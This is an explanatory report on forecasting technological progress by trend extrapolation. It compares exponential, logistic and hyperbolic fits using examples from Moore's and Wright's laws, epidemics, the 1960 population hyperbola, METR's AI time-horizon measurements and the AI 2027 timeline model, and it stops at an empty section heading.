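# Forecasting technological breakthroughs: trend lines, the processes behind them, and why advances look sudden

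## What does a trend forecast assume?

Technology forecasting estimates what a technology will be able to do, or what it will cost, at some future date. Some forecasters ask panels of experts. Others work from measurements, and many of those use trend extrapolation. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) breaks this method into two steps, fitting a curve to past data and then extending the same curve into the future. Researchers have drawn such curves for the cost of solar electricity, the number of transistors on a chip, the price of putting a kilogram into orbit and, more recently, the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete. The method needs no theory of why the technology improves, which makes it easy to apply, but the forecaster has to choose a curve without knowing what is producing the trend.

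Suppose someone measures a quantity once a year for five years and gets 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. An exponential curve passes exactly through all five values. A logistic curve that levels off at 200 and a hyperbolic curve that grows toward infinity both pass very close to them. In the table, all three curves start at 1 and reach 16 in year 4.

| Year | Measured | Exponential | Logistic (ceiling 200) | Hyperbolic (power 1.1) |
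|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | | 64 | 53 | 91 |
| 8 | | 256 | 120 | 750 |
| 10 | | 1,024 | 172 | 10,900 |

Up to year 4, the logistic curve stays within 3% of every measurement and the hyperbolic curve within 10%, and much real data is noisier than that. By year 10 the highest forecast is over sixty times the lowest, and by year 17 the hyperbolic curve is undefined.

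### Growth functions and the processes behind them

A growth function is the mathematical rule by which a quantity grows. A generating process is whatever causes the measurements to come out as they do, such as spending, research effort, and the help that one improvement gives to the next. The two can differ greatly. The density of computer chips, for example, has grown roughly exponentially for decades, but *The real cost of sequencing* describes that growth as a series of S-curves, one for each innovation, each of which took off and then levelled out. On this account, the exponential trend continues only as long as new innovations take over from those that have levelled out.

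The simplest way to write a growth function is as a rule for the rate of change, dA/dt, of a quantity A.

If dA/dt = k, where k is a constant, the quantity A gains the same amount every year. Growth is linear, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

If dA/dt = kA, A grows at a rate proportional to its current size. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of an animal population, where k is the birth rate minus the death rate. The solution is exponential growth, A = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting value. The curve keeps getting steeper, but it is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The doubling time is constant at ln 2/k, or about 0.69/k.

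The logistic rule, dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), adds a ceiling K. While A is tiny compared with K, the bracketed term is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As A rises, that term shrinks. Absolute growth is fastest at half the ceiling and then slows, which gives the curve its S-shape. The doubling time starts near 0.69/k and lengthens, and A never doubles again once it has passed K/2. Ord compares the extra term to overcrowding, which is present from the start but too small to notice until late.

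Hyperbolic growth follows dA/dt = kA^p, with a power p above 1. The percentage growth rate rises as A rises, so each doubling time is shorter than the last by the same factor. With p = 2, every doubling takes half as long as the one before; with p = 1.1, as in the table, it takes about 7% less time. These intervals add up to a finite total, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real process to reach infinity. People who use hyperbolic models for AI claim only that the curve may fit well over some important period before something stops the growth.

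"Superexponential" is the broader term for any growth whose percentage rate keeps rising. Such growth need not become infinite in finite time. Ord's example is dA/dt = A log A, which eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at every future time.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law began as a statement about chips. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) states it as a doubling of the number of transistors on an integrated circuit about every two years on average. Forecasters have since generalised it to other technologies. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) take it to mean that costs tend to fall exponentially with time, at a rate that differs between technologies. The formula is cost = c₀e^(−mt), where c₀ is the starting cost, m is the technology's rate of decline and t is the time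 elapsed. Once the forecaster has estimated m from past costs, the predicted cost depends only on the date.

Even with a rule this simple, a forecaster must decide where the forecast starts. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues extend the average trend line through all the data. Their forecast for solar electricity begins with a sudden drop because more expensive materials had recently pushed the actual cost above the line. Farmer and Lafond instead start from the latest cost. They treat cost as a random walk with drift, in which it changes each year by a steady decline plus a random shock.

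Wright's law relates cost to the total number of units produced rather than to time. In 1936 Theodore Wright described how the cost of building aeroplanes fell as factories made more of them. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), he attributed the fall in labour costs to workers learning the manufacturing process and having better tools, and he considered only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design. The formula is cost = c₀x^(−w), where x is cumulative production, so every doubling of x cuts cost by the same percentage. *From Sputnik to Starship* fits this rule to space launches and finds that a 1% increase in cumulative payload goes with a 0.34% fall in cost per kilogram, or about 21% for each doubling. The launch data include new generations of rocket as well as practice at building old ones, so this use of the law goes well beyond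 the fixed designs Wright considered.

The two rules disagree about what causes progress. Under Moore's law, cost falls regardless of how much anyone makes or spends, while under Wright's law it stops falling when production stops. But they are hard to tell apart in most data. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, Moore's formula becomes Wright's, with w = m/g, a point that Nagy and colleagues credit to Sahal. For example, if a product's cumulative production doubles every two years and its cost falls 21% with each doubling, both rules fit perfectly. If production then slows so that the next doubling takes four years, cost should still fall 21% every two years under Moore's law, but should take four years to fall that much under Wright's. Nagy and colleagues found that the two rules forecast almost equally well across 62 technologies, but anyone who uses Wright's law to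 predict a date has to forecast production first.

### What has to stay the same

Whichever rule a forecaster picks, extending it takes three things for granted.

A trend forecast assumes that its measure keeps the same meaning over time. Nagy and colleagues track the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of a technology, but they admit that the unit may change. A transistor inside a modern chip, for example, performs quite differently from the separate component of earlier decades. They also note that buyers may come to care less about cost and more about something else. The cost per transistor can keep following a smooth trend while progress on what people wanted from transistors speeds up or stalls.

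A trend forecast assumes that the causes of the trend will keep acting as they did, which may require some of them to keep growing. *The real cost of sequencing* compares Moore's law with Rock's law, under which the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years, and adds that the chip industry used Moore's law to plan its research cycles. On that account, the steady trend depended on rising investment and on companies deciding to keep pace with it. If investment had stopped rising, the earlier data on transistor counts might have given no warning. For AI, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, name several causes that could change. Training systems to act as agents, and later the automation of AI research, would more likely speed the trend up, while changes in the scaling of computing power could slow it.

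The chosen function also has to hold outside the range of the data. Tsai and colleagues write that success in extrapolation depends on selecting a suitable curve, which is true, but the data can only show whether a curve is suitable within the range they cover. In the table above, the ceiling of 200 barely affects the first five values. A forecaster who picks the exponential therefore assumes that there is no ceiling nearby, while one who picks the logistic assumes that there is one and usually has to guess its height.

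Extending a trend line is a reasonable way to forecast. Someone who models the causes instead has to make an assumption about each of them, and those assumptions can be wrong too. A long, steady record is at least evidence that the causes, whatever they are, have together kept the trend going so far.

### Breakthroughs and discontinuities

The failure that people worry about most is a jump, a word that covers two different events. A breakthrough is an advance that makes possible something that was not possible before. A discontinuity is a single advance on a measured trend that is worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of historical technologies meant to inform expectations about AI, measures its cases in years of earlier progress. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, calls a discontinuity large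 if it exceeds a century of earlier progress, and counts those of ten to a hundred years separately. This report uses a threshold of ten years.

The second transatlantic telegraph cable was a discontinuity but not a breakthrough. The forum post *AI Impacts*, which collects the project's cases, lists the cable's effect in 1866 on the speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic as 1,335 years of progress at the previous rate. But a cable had already carried messages across the ocean in 1858. One could argue that a big enough gain in speed makes new things possible, so the line between a discontinuity and a breakthrough is not sharp. The figure also depends heavily on the previous rate, because when progress has been very slow, even a moderate improvement equals centuries of it.

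Chips are the opposite case. Each new chip technology allowed higher densities than the previous one could reach, but transistor counts kept growing at roughly the same pace, so the trend line alone did not show these breakthroughs.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Much of the recent argument about AI trends concerns the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length means how long the task takes a skilled human. Unlike a price or a transistor count, the time horizon is a statistical estimate.

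METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version used by Kwa and colleagues had about 170. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. One of the longest tasks, rewriting part of a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster, takes eight hours. METR times skilled professionals on the tasks and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. The later set of 228 tasks typically had about four human attempts per task, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For the 29% of tasks without a usable timing, METR uses an expert's estimate.

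The AI then attempts every task several times on its own, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. To turn the results into one number, Kwa and colleagues fit

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the length of the task and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit chooses h and β for each AI. When t equals h the bracket is zero, σ gives one half, and so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β governs how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than h. With a factor of five, an AI whose horizon is one hour would succeed at 80% of twelve-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour ones.

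METR plots this logistic curve against task length for a single AI, not against release date, so it doesn't imply a ceiling on progress over time. METR then draws a second curve, the trend in horizons, through the estimates for successive models.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the AI works. The AI is usually several times faster than a person on tasks that it completes. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and success on individual tasks varies widely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of a competent newcomer to the project, so someone who already knew the code would be quicker.

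Individual time horizon estimates are rough. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Estimates also depend on measurement conventions. METR leaves out failed human attempts because, it says, people often failed for irrelevant reasons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an informal reanalysis posted on a forum, finds that counting those attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. Such errors matter less to the trend, because anything that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its doubling time.

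An error that varies with task length is more serious, because it bends the trend line. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight-line link between log task length and difficulty with a flexible curve, and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AIs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the longer tasks in METR's earlier set had estimated lengths rather than human timings, and METR has acknowledged that systematic errors in those estimates could distort its picture of how fast progress was accelerating in 2025. It also warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extends the method. According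 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the new tasks are more open-ended and would take people far longer, though those lengths are again estimates.

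## Can past data show which process is producing them?

Past data can rule out some processes, but often too late for a useful forecast. An exponential and a logistic curve start out almost identical, and simple algebra gives the exact gap between them at any later time.

### How late a ceiling becomes visible

The solution of the logistic rule dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K) is

A(t) = K/(1 + Ce^(−kt)),

where K is the ceiling and C depends on the starting value. Early on, Ce^(−kt) is much larger than 1, and the curve is very close to the exponential

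E(t) = (K/C)e^(kt),

which is the path the quantity would follow if there were no ceiling. Dividing A by E gives

A/E = Ce^(−kt)/(1 + Ce^(−kt)) = 1 − A/K.

A logistic curve falls below the exponential it follows early on by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. At 1% of the ceiling it is 1% below the exponential, and at 5% it is 5% below.

A quantity at 5% of its ceiling is only about four doublings from reaching it, yet few people would notice that its growth has slowed. If it used to double every 12 months, its current growth rate implies a doubling time of 12.6 months.

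In practice the gap is even harder to see, because nobody knows the early exponential. A forecaster has to fit one to the same measurements, and the bend lowers the fitted growth rate, which keeps the fitted curve closer to the data. Suppose someone takes five error-free yearly measurements from a logistic curve whose early exponential doubles every year. The table gives the largest difference between the measurements and the best-fitting exponential (by least squares on a logarithmic scale).

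| Share of ceiling at the last measurement | Gap below the early exponential | Doublings until the early exponential hits the ceiling | Largest miss of the fitted exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 4.2 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 10% | 3.2 | 1.7% |
| 20% | 20% | 2.0 | 3.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 8.6% |

With measurement errors of 10%, these five points could not rule out an exponential even when the quantity had reached half its ceiling. Five years later, the fitted exponential would be at eight times the ceiling. Some series have larger errors. For example, METR's interval for one model's time horizon ran from under half the estimate to over four times it.

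Early estimates of a ceiling are unstable because the same formula, rearranged, gives the ceiling as the present value divided by the gap. If the gap is 5%, the ceiling is 20 times the present value. But if the gap could be anything from 2% to 8%, the ceiling could be anything from 12.5 to 50 times the present value.

### Forecasting the peak of an epidemic

Epidemics are a good test of this because they grow exponentially and eventually decline. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) asked whether anyone could have forecast the peak of Spain's first COVID-19 wave while cases were still rising.

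In their model, susceptible people become infected, and infected people recover or die at a combined rate r + μ. Lockdown moves susceptible people into confinement at a rate q, and they leave it at a rate p because they have essential jobs or break the rules. At first, infections grow at the rate (R₀ − 1)(r + μ), where R₀ is the number of people each case infects at the outset. Once lockdown takes full effect, the rate settles at (R₀p/(p + q) − 1)(r + μ). The epidemic shrinks if R₀p/(p + q) is below 1, but if it is above 1, exponential growth resumes at a slower pace until too few susceptible people remain to sustain it. The curve bends in both cases, so a bend on its own doesn't mean that a peak is coming.

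Castro and colleagues fitted this model to official daily counts from 1 to 29 March 2020. They used a Bayesian method, which yields a range of parameter values compatible with the data instead of a single best set. The model matched the past counts well, but only 26% of the compatible parameter sets led to a peak. In the rest, lockdown merely slowed the spread. The 95% band of forecasts ran from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth.

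The peak came around 18 April, but Spain had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended. The closure changed the process the model described, so the date of the peak doesn't make the 26% a bad forecast.

To test whether poor records from those weeks caused the uncertainty, the researchers generated perfect data from their own model, with parameters under which lockdown fails, and fitted the model to those data. The forecasts still varied widely and gave lockdown a 3% chance of success. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range. Even three weeks after the real peak, the predicted date at which cases would fall below 1,000 was uncertain by about three months.

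The width of the fan must depend partly on this particular model and on the parameter values the researchers allowed beforehand. But the cause is more general, since exponential growth turns a small error in a rate into a large error in the outcome. Chance also matters. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* finds that, unless controls are extremely effective, the final size of an outbreak stays highly uncertain even if the parameters are known perfectly.

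Studies of other outbreaks mostly agree that turning points are easier to recognise than to predict. The method in *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* could detect the turning points of Toronto's SARS outbreak only 5 to 10 days after they had happened. For Zika in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that estimates of the final number of cases settled only once the data ran slightly past the turning point, as expected from the arithmetic of the gap. However, *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* reports a forecast, finished on 10 April 2022, that correctly put the turning point on 13 April. That is a lead of only three days, and Castro and colleagues also accept that forecasts can be reliable over a short period.

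Technology forecasters face the same difficulty. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) compared S-curve forecasts with ARIMA, a standard statistical method that projects a series from its own recent behaviour, using the number of research papers in a field as a stand-in for its development. The S-curves did about as well as ARIMA for most technologies, but their percentage error was about a hundred times larger for a few emerging ones, where a forecaster has seen only the beginning of the curve. Paper counts are a loose measure of progress, so the result may not carry over to costs or performance.

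### When two causes grow together

A longer series would eventually reveal a ceiling. It may never separate two causes that grow in step, which is why Moore's law and Wright's law are so hard to tell apart. Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, works out what happens when time and production both matter. He writes cost as

cost = c₀e^(−ht)Y^(−b),

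where Y is cumulative output, b is the true strength of learning from production, and h is the rate of progress from everything else, such as research, economies of scale and inventions made in other industries. If output has long grown at a steady rate g, cumulative output grows at g too, and cost falls at the rate

p = h + bg.

An observer can measure p and g, but that leaves one equation with two unknowns, h and b. Suppose cost falls 2% a year while output grows 10%. Learning could account for all of the fall in cost (h = 0, b = 0.2), half of it (h = 1%, b = 0.1) or none of it (h = 2%, b = 0). All three explanations fit the data perfectly, no matter how many years the data cover.

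Analysts usually plot cost against cumulative output and attribute the slope to learning. The slope is p/g, which equals b + h/g, so this overestimates the effect of learning by h/g whenever other progress is also lowering costs.

Nordhaus then allows for the fact that people buy more of a product as it gets cheaper. He sets g = εp + z, where ε is the percentage rise in demand for each 1% fall in price, and z is growth in demand from other sources, such as rising incomes. Solving the two equations together gives an apparent learning coefficient of

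β = (h + bz)/(εh + z),

which exceeds the true one by h(1 − εb)/(εh + z). The bias is upward as long as h is positive and εb is below 1. (If εb were 1 or more, falling costs and rising sales would feed each other too strongly for steady growth to exist.)

In his example, demand grows 4% a year on its own, ε is 1, other progress cuts costs by 1% a year, and there is no learning. Output then grows 5% a year, and the apparent learning coefficient is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. Someone fitting Wright's law would conclude that each doubling of production cuts costs by 13%. If the true coefficient is 0.25 instead of zero, the apparent one is 0.4, and a real 16% saving per doubling looks like 24%.

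Nordhaus found that adding a time trend to the fit made the estimates erratic. For American business as a whole from 1948 to 2007, the learning coefficient was 0.28 without a time trend and 2.15 with one, which would mean that each doubling of output cut costs by 77%. Across 34 industries, the estimates with and without a time trend had a correlation of 0.009. Broad industries change what they make over sixty years, so these figures are a poor test of Wright's law for a single product. But they do show that when time and production rise together, the data do little to separate their effects.

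The split between learning and other progress may not matter for a pure forecast, because cost keeps falling at the rate p as long as output keeps growing at the same rate. It does matter to someone who intends to change production. A government that believes in strong learning will subsidise early production to make later units cheap. Nordhaus calculates that such a government would underestimate the full cost of an extra unit by 39% to 51% if it assumed a learning coefficient of 0.2, the discount rate was 5% and none of the progress actually came from learning.

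### Does productivity grow by percentages or by additions?

Economists measure technical progress by total factor productivity (TFP), the output that a country gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Their models generally assume that TFP grows exponentially, by a constant percentage each year, but Philippon (2023) argues in *Additive Growth* that it grows by a fixed amount. With American TFP set to 1 in 1947, he estimates that it rises by about 0.025 a year. That was 2.5% growth at first, but only 1.25% by the time TFP had doubled. On this view, the well-known slowdown in productivity growth occurs because the yearly increase stays the same while the level of TFP rises.

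Economists could have missed this because exponential and linear growth are hard to tell apart at first. If x is the initial annual growth rate times the number of years, an exponential exceeds a straight line with the same initial slope by e^x − 1 − x, or roughly x²/2, as a fraction of the starting level. At 2% growth, the gap takes ten years to reach 2%, which is only twice a measurement error of 1%. Actual growth also varies from year to year, so a proper test needs much longer.

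Philippon's data cover 23 countries over 129 years. For each country, he repeatedly forecast TFP from the trend up to that point, using an additive model, in which TFP grows by a constant amount, and an exponential model, in which it grows by a constant percentage. The additive model was more accurate in all 23 countries, and the exponential model's ten-year errors were 30% to 60% higher. He also tested how often chance could produce such a result for the postwar United States, where the additive model's typical ten-year error was about 1.5 percentage points smaller. In 5,000 simulated economies with exponential growth, the additive model was more accurate about a quarter of the time, but it was more accurate by that much in only 2% of the simulations. Among simulations in which growth happened to slow down, as it did in reality, the figure is 4%.

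There is fairly strong evidence that productivity has not grown at a constant percentage rate. The evidence that it has grown by steady amounts is weaker over the very long run, because the size of those amounts has changed. Philippon finds that they became larger around 1930 in the United States, and he finds earlier increases around 1650 and 1830 in British data on income per person. A forecaster who extended the straight line in 1925 would have missed the faster progress after 1930. Over several centuries, a series of increasingly steep lines is similar to a curve that bends upwards.

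Researchers also disagree about why percentage growth has slowed. Bloom and colleagues, whose case studies Philippon discusses, argue that new ideas are getting harder to find, so sustaining growth takes more and more research. Guzey and colleagues reply that this conclusion depends on the measure of productivity. The shape of the curve can't show which view is right. Philippon uses a rule from the economist Chad Jones, dA/dt = A^φ × L, where L is research effort and φ describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. He reads his result as φ = 0, meaning that past discoveries make new ones neither easier nor harder. But if φ is zero, additions stay constant only when research effort does. If effort has risen, constant additions imply a negative φ, meaning that ideas have become harder to find. Measured research effort has risen a great deal, though Philippon points out that formal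 research spending captures only part of the work behind innovation.

### The population hyperbola of 1960

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a hyperbola to them. Their formula was

N = 179 billion/(t₀ − t)^0.99,

and the date t₀, at which population would become infinite, came out as 2026.87, or 13 November 2026. The typical deviation of the data from the curve was about 7%. By the authors' own calculation, Napoleon could have used the same method to predict the date to within 30 years.

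In most species, crowding slows growth, which gives a logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues also suggested why humans are different: they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population is better at overcoming the hazards of nature and grows faster. If the percentage growth rate is proportional to the population, the result is hyperbolic growth with a power of 2, very close to what they found. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) describes this loop as population growth driving technological progress.

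Von Foerster and his colleagues did not expect an infinite population. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster used the equation to make a point, and that the group wanted governments to bring birth rates down. Their forecast depended on growth continuing as before, and for a while it did rather well. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 check, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* finds population still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the date. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) has population starting to fall behind around 1993, and the physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* puts the departure around 2000. For 2020 the formula gives about 27 billion people, more than three times the real number.

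The process behind population growth changed long before the total left the hyperbolic curve. According to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the population explosion peaked in the early 1960s. Population had been growing because medicine, hygiene and better food supplies kept more children alive. As fewer children died, families chose to have fewer children, especially once contraception and city life had spread. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. The hyperbola required growth to rise from about 1.5% a year in 1960 to about 3% in 1993, but for roughly thirty years the total stayed on or above the curve while the growth rate was falling. Anyone who tracked births and deaths could have predicted the curve's failure decades earlier than someone who tracked only the total.

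The date was less certain than the published error of 5.5 years suggested, because that figure assumed the chosen curve was correct. *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonable fit with a singular date near 2100 and an exponent of 1.17 instead of 0.99. A companion post, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, also fits the population record after adding a ceiling to the model. These fits were made by eye, but they show that two thousand years of population totals did not establish the date of a singularity, or even whether there would be one.

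Starting from the 1960 hyperbola, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* how soon an observer could tell accelerating growth from exponential growth. In their model, improvements arrive at random times. The average wait stays the same under exponential growth, but under accelerating growth it is multiplied by e^(−ℓ) after each improvement. To keep the risk of mistaking either kind of growth for the other at 5%, the observer needs roughly 3.2 × ℓ^(−2/3) improvements. If each improvement is a doubling and each doubling takes about 24% less time than the one before, the observer needs about eight doublings. After nine, under 9% of the original expected time before the singularity remains. Acceleration can be detected earlier when the improvements are smaller. With steps of 5% and the same underlying acceleration, the formula gives about 45 steps, when some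 40% of the expected time remains.

This observer has the advantage of seeing each improvement as it happens and knowing both the original pace and exactly how strong the acceleration would be. Li and colleagues suggest but don't prove that an observer who didn't know the original pace would need about 1.6 times as many improvements.

### What would help to tell processes apart

A longer series helps if the process stayed the same throughout. In the logistic example above, an exponential fitted to five yearly points ending at 20% of the ceiling was off by at most 3.4%. With ten points, the last one falls about 9% below the fitted curve, because the earlier points keep the fitted slope steep. But a longer series is also more likely to include a change like the one Philippon finds around 1930. And while output grows at a constant rate, more data can't separate learning from other progress.

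Data on the causes can help more than extra years of the same measurement. Birth and death rates would have exposed the weakness of the population hyperbola. In the Zika study, the researchers knew that mosquito numbers in Brazil fall sharply from May, so the epidemic would probably reach its turning point before then. Fixing a plausible turning point made their estimate of the epidemic's final size more stable. Such data don't always work well in a model, however. Castro and colleagues note that phone locations could be used to estimate how well people obey a lockdown, but that a simple model leaves out so much that the measured value may not be the one that makes it fit.

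Another way to separate learning from other progress is to compare industries. If many industries share the same h and b but their output grows at different rates, Nordhaus's equation p = h + bg describes a straight line across them, with learning (b) as its slope and other progress (h) as its intercept. But industries probably don't share the same h. Prices fall faster in industries with more of this other progress, so those industries sell more, which makes learning look stronger than it is.

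Researchers need a change in production that has nothing to do with cost, such as a sudden wartime order. Moore's law and Wright's law then give different forecasts, and researchers can use later costs to see how much of the progress came from learning. Such natural experiments are rare because people usually intervene in response to what is being measured. Spain, for example, tightened its lockdown because cases were rising. Cases then peaked, but the earlier measures may also have helped end the rise.

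## What happened when rival curves were fitted to AI progress?

METR published its first trend in time horizons in March 2025. Within a year, other researchers had fitted hyperbolic and logistic curves to much the same data. One of those curves gives an infinite time horizon for 2030, and another gives a few hours. METR has since measured several more models, and the results rule out some of the curves.

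### METR's exponential and its starting date

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which shows the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 onwards. Release date accounts for 98% of the variation in the log horizons, and the exponential fits much better than the linear and hyperbolic curves they compared it with. The 98% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the horizons run from a few seconds to a few hours, and most curves that rise steadily across that range would account for much of the variation.

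The doubling time depends heavily on where the fit begins. In January 2026 METR moved to a new set of tasks, which increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling times below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last column shows how long it would take to go from a five-hour horizon, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.5, to 160 hours, about a month of full-time work.

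| Fit begins in | Doubling time | Growth per year | From five hours to a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 2.7 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 1.8 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1.2 years |

Other recent estimates fall between the last two rows. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts the growth in horizons at about sixfold over nine months, or a doubling every 106 days. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts it at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days.

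In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the fastest rate in the table, so it doesn't explain the difference between the rows.

Fits that start later show faster growth. Progress may be speeding up continuously, in which case future doubling times will be even shorter than 89 days. It may have sped up once, around 2024, and continued at the new rate since. Or recent models may have had a temporary boost, in which case growth will slow again.

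### AI 2027 and the ever-shorter doubling

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, came with a model for forecasting "superhuman coders", AIs that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One version of the model starts in 2025 with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes (the length of task at which an AI succeeds four times out of five) and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Its two main forecasters each gave about 40% probability to exponential growth and about the same to a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

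On that curve the doublings take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. The first n of them take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months, ten times the length of the first doubling. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into less than four years. In general, if the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the horizon after time t is

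H(t) = H₀/(1 − αt/T₀)^s, where s = −ln 2/ln(1 − α).

With α = 0.1, s is about 6.6. This is hyperbolic growth, with a power of about 1.15 in the rule dH/dt = kH^p.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, works through this formula and shows how little the starting point matters. The curve becomes infinite at time T₀/α whether the first horizon is 15 minutes or a nanosecond. The target hardly matters either. One forecaster thought superhuman coding would require a horizon of 1.5 months, and the other thought ten years. At 2,000 working hours to a year, the exponential reaches the lower target in 45 months and the higher one in 73. The superexponential reaches them in 29 and 37 months, so making the target 80 times longer adds only eight months.

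However, the forecast is very sensitive to α. The horizon becomes infinite after seven and a half years if each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, but in under two years if each is 20% shorter. The original model fixed α at 10% in every simulation, although Lifland, one of the two forecasters, allowed for uncertainty about it in a later version.

titotal tested whether the data favoured this curve by fitting it and another superexponential curve, whose growth rate rises more gently, to METR's horizons. Both curves had three adjustable parameters, and they fitted almost equally well. By 2030, the first gave an infinite horizon, while the second gave a horizon of a few months.

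titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data points to trust, and recorded when their 80% horizons would reach the two forecasters' targets.

| Story | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% shorter than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential, with AI also speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast exponential of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
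| Growth speeds up gently | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| A logistic curve levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

titotal didn't consider the six equally likely and endorsed none of them. Some of them also ignore the earliest models, so "fits the data" is a generous description. But an argument for dropping awkward points is easy to find when there are so few points to begin with.

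One of the reasons AI 2027 gave for its curve was that the delay between training a model and releasing it had shrunk. But titotal pointed out that a shorter delay would make recent progress look faster than it was, because newer models would appear on the graph sooner after completion than older ones did. Lifland agreed to withdraw the argument.

Another reason was that long tasks may demand few new skills. Someone who can manage a one-month project can probably manage a two-month one, while going from one day to two may be harder. A month is nearly five doublings longer than a day, so under the 10% rule, going from one month to two takes about 60% as long as going from one day to two. titotal doubted that this would hold for AIs, which learn from examples, because there are many more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones.

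Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the scenario's authors, replied that a forecast shouldn't leave out an important possibility just because there was little data on it. They conceded that the choice of function was fairly arbitrary, but found it hard to believe that going from a 100-year task to a 1,000-year one would be as difficult as going from one day to ten. They also thought titotal's gentler curve was less plausible than their own if growth was superexponential at all. Their argument is a reason to expect some acceleration, but it doesn't give a value for α, on which the date depends.

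The authors had also shared a graph of an accelerating curve that new AI models appeared to fit. titotal found that the curve didn't come from the forecasting model, and Lifland compared it with actual simulations and agreed that it wasn't representative. A new AI model's fit to the curve was therefore weak evidence for the forecast.

### How much the recent speed-up is worth

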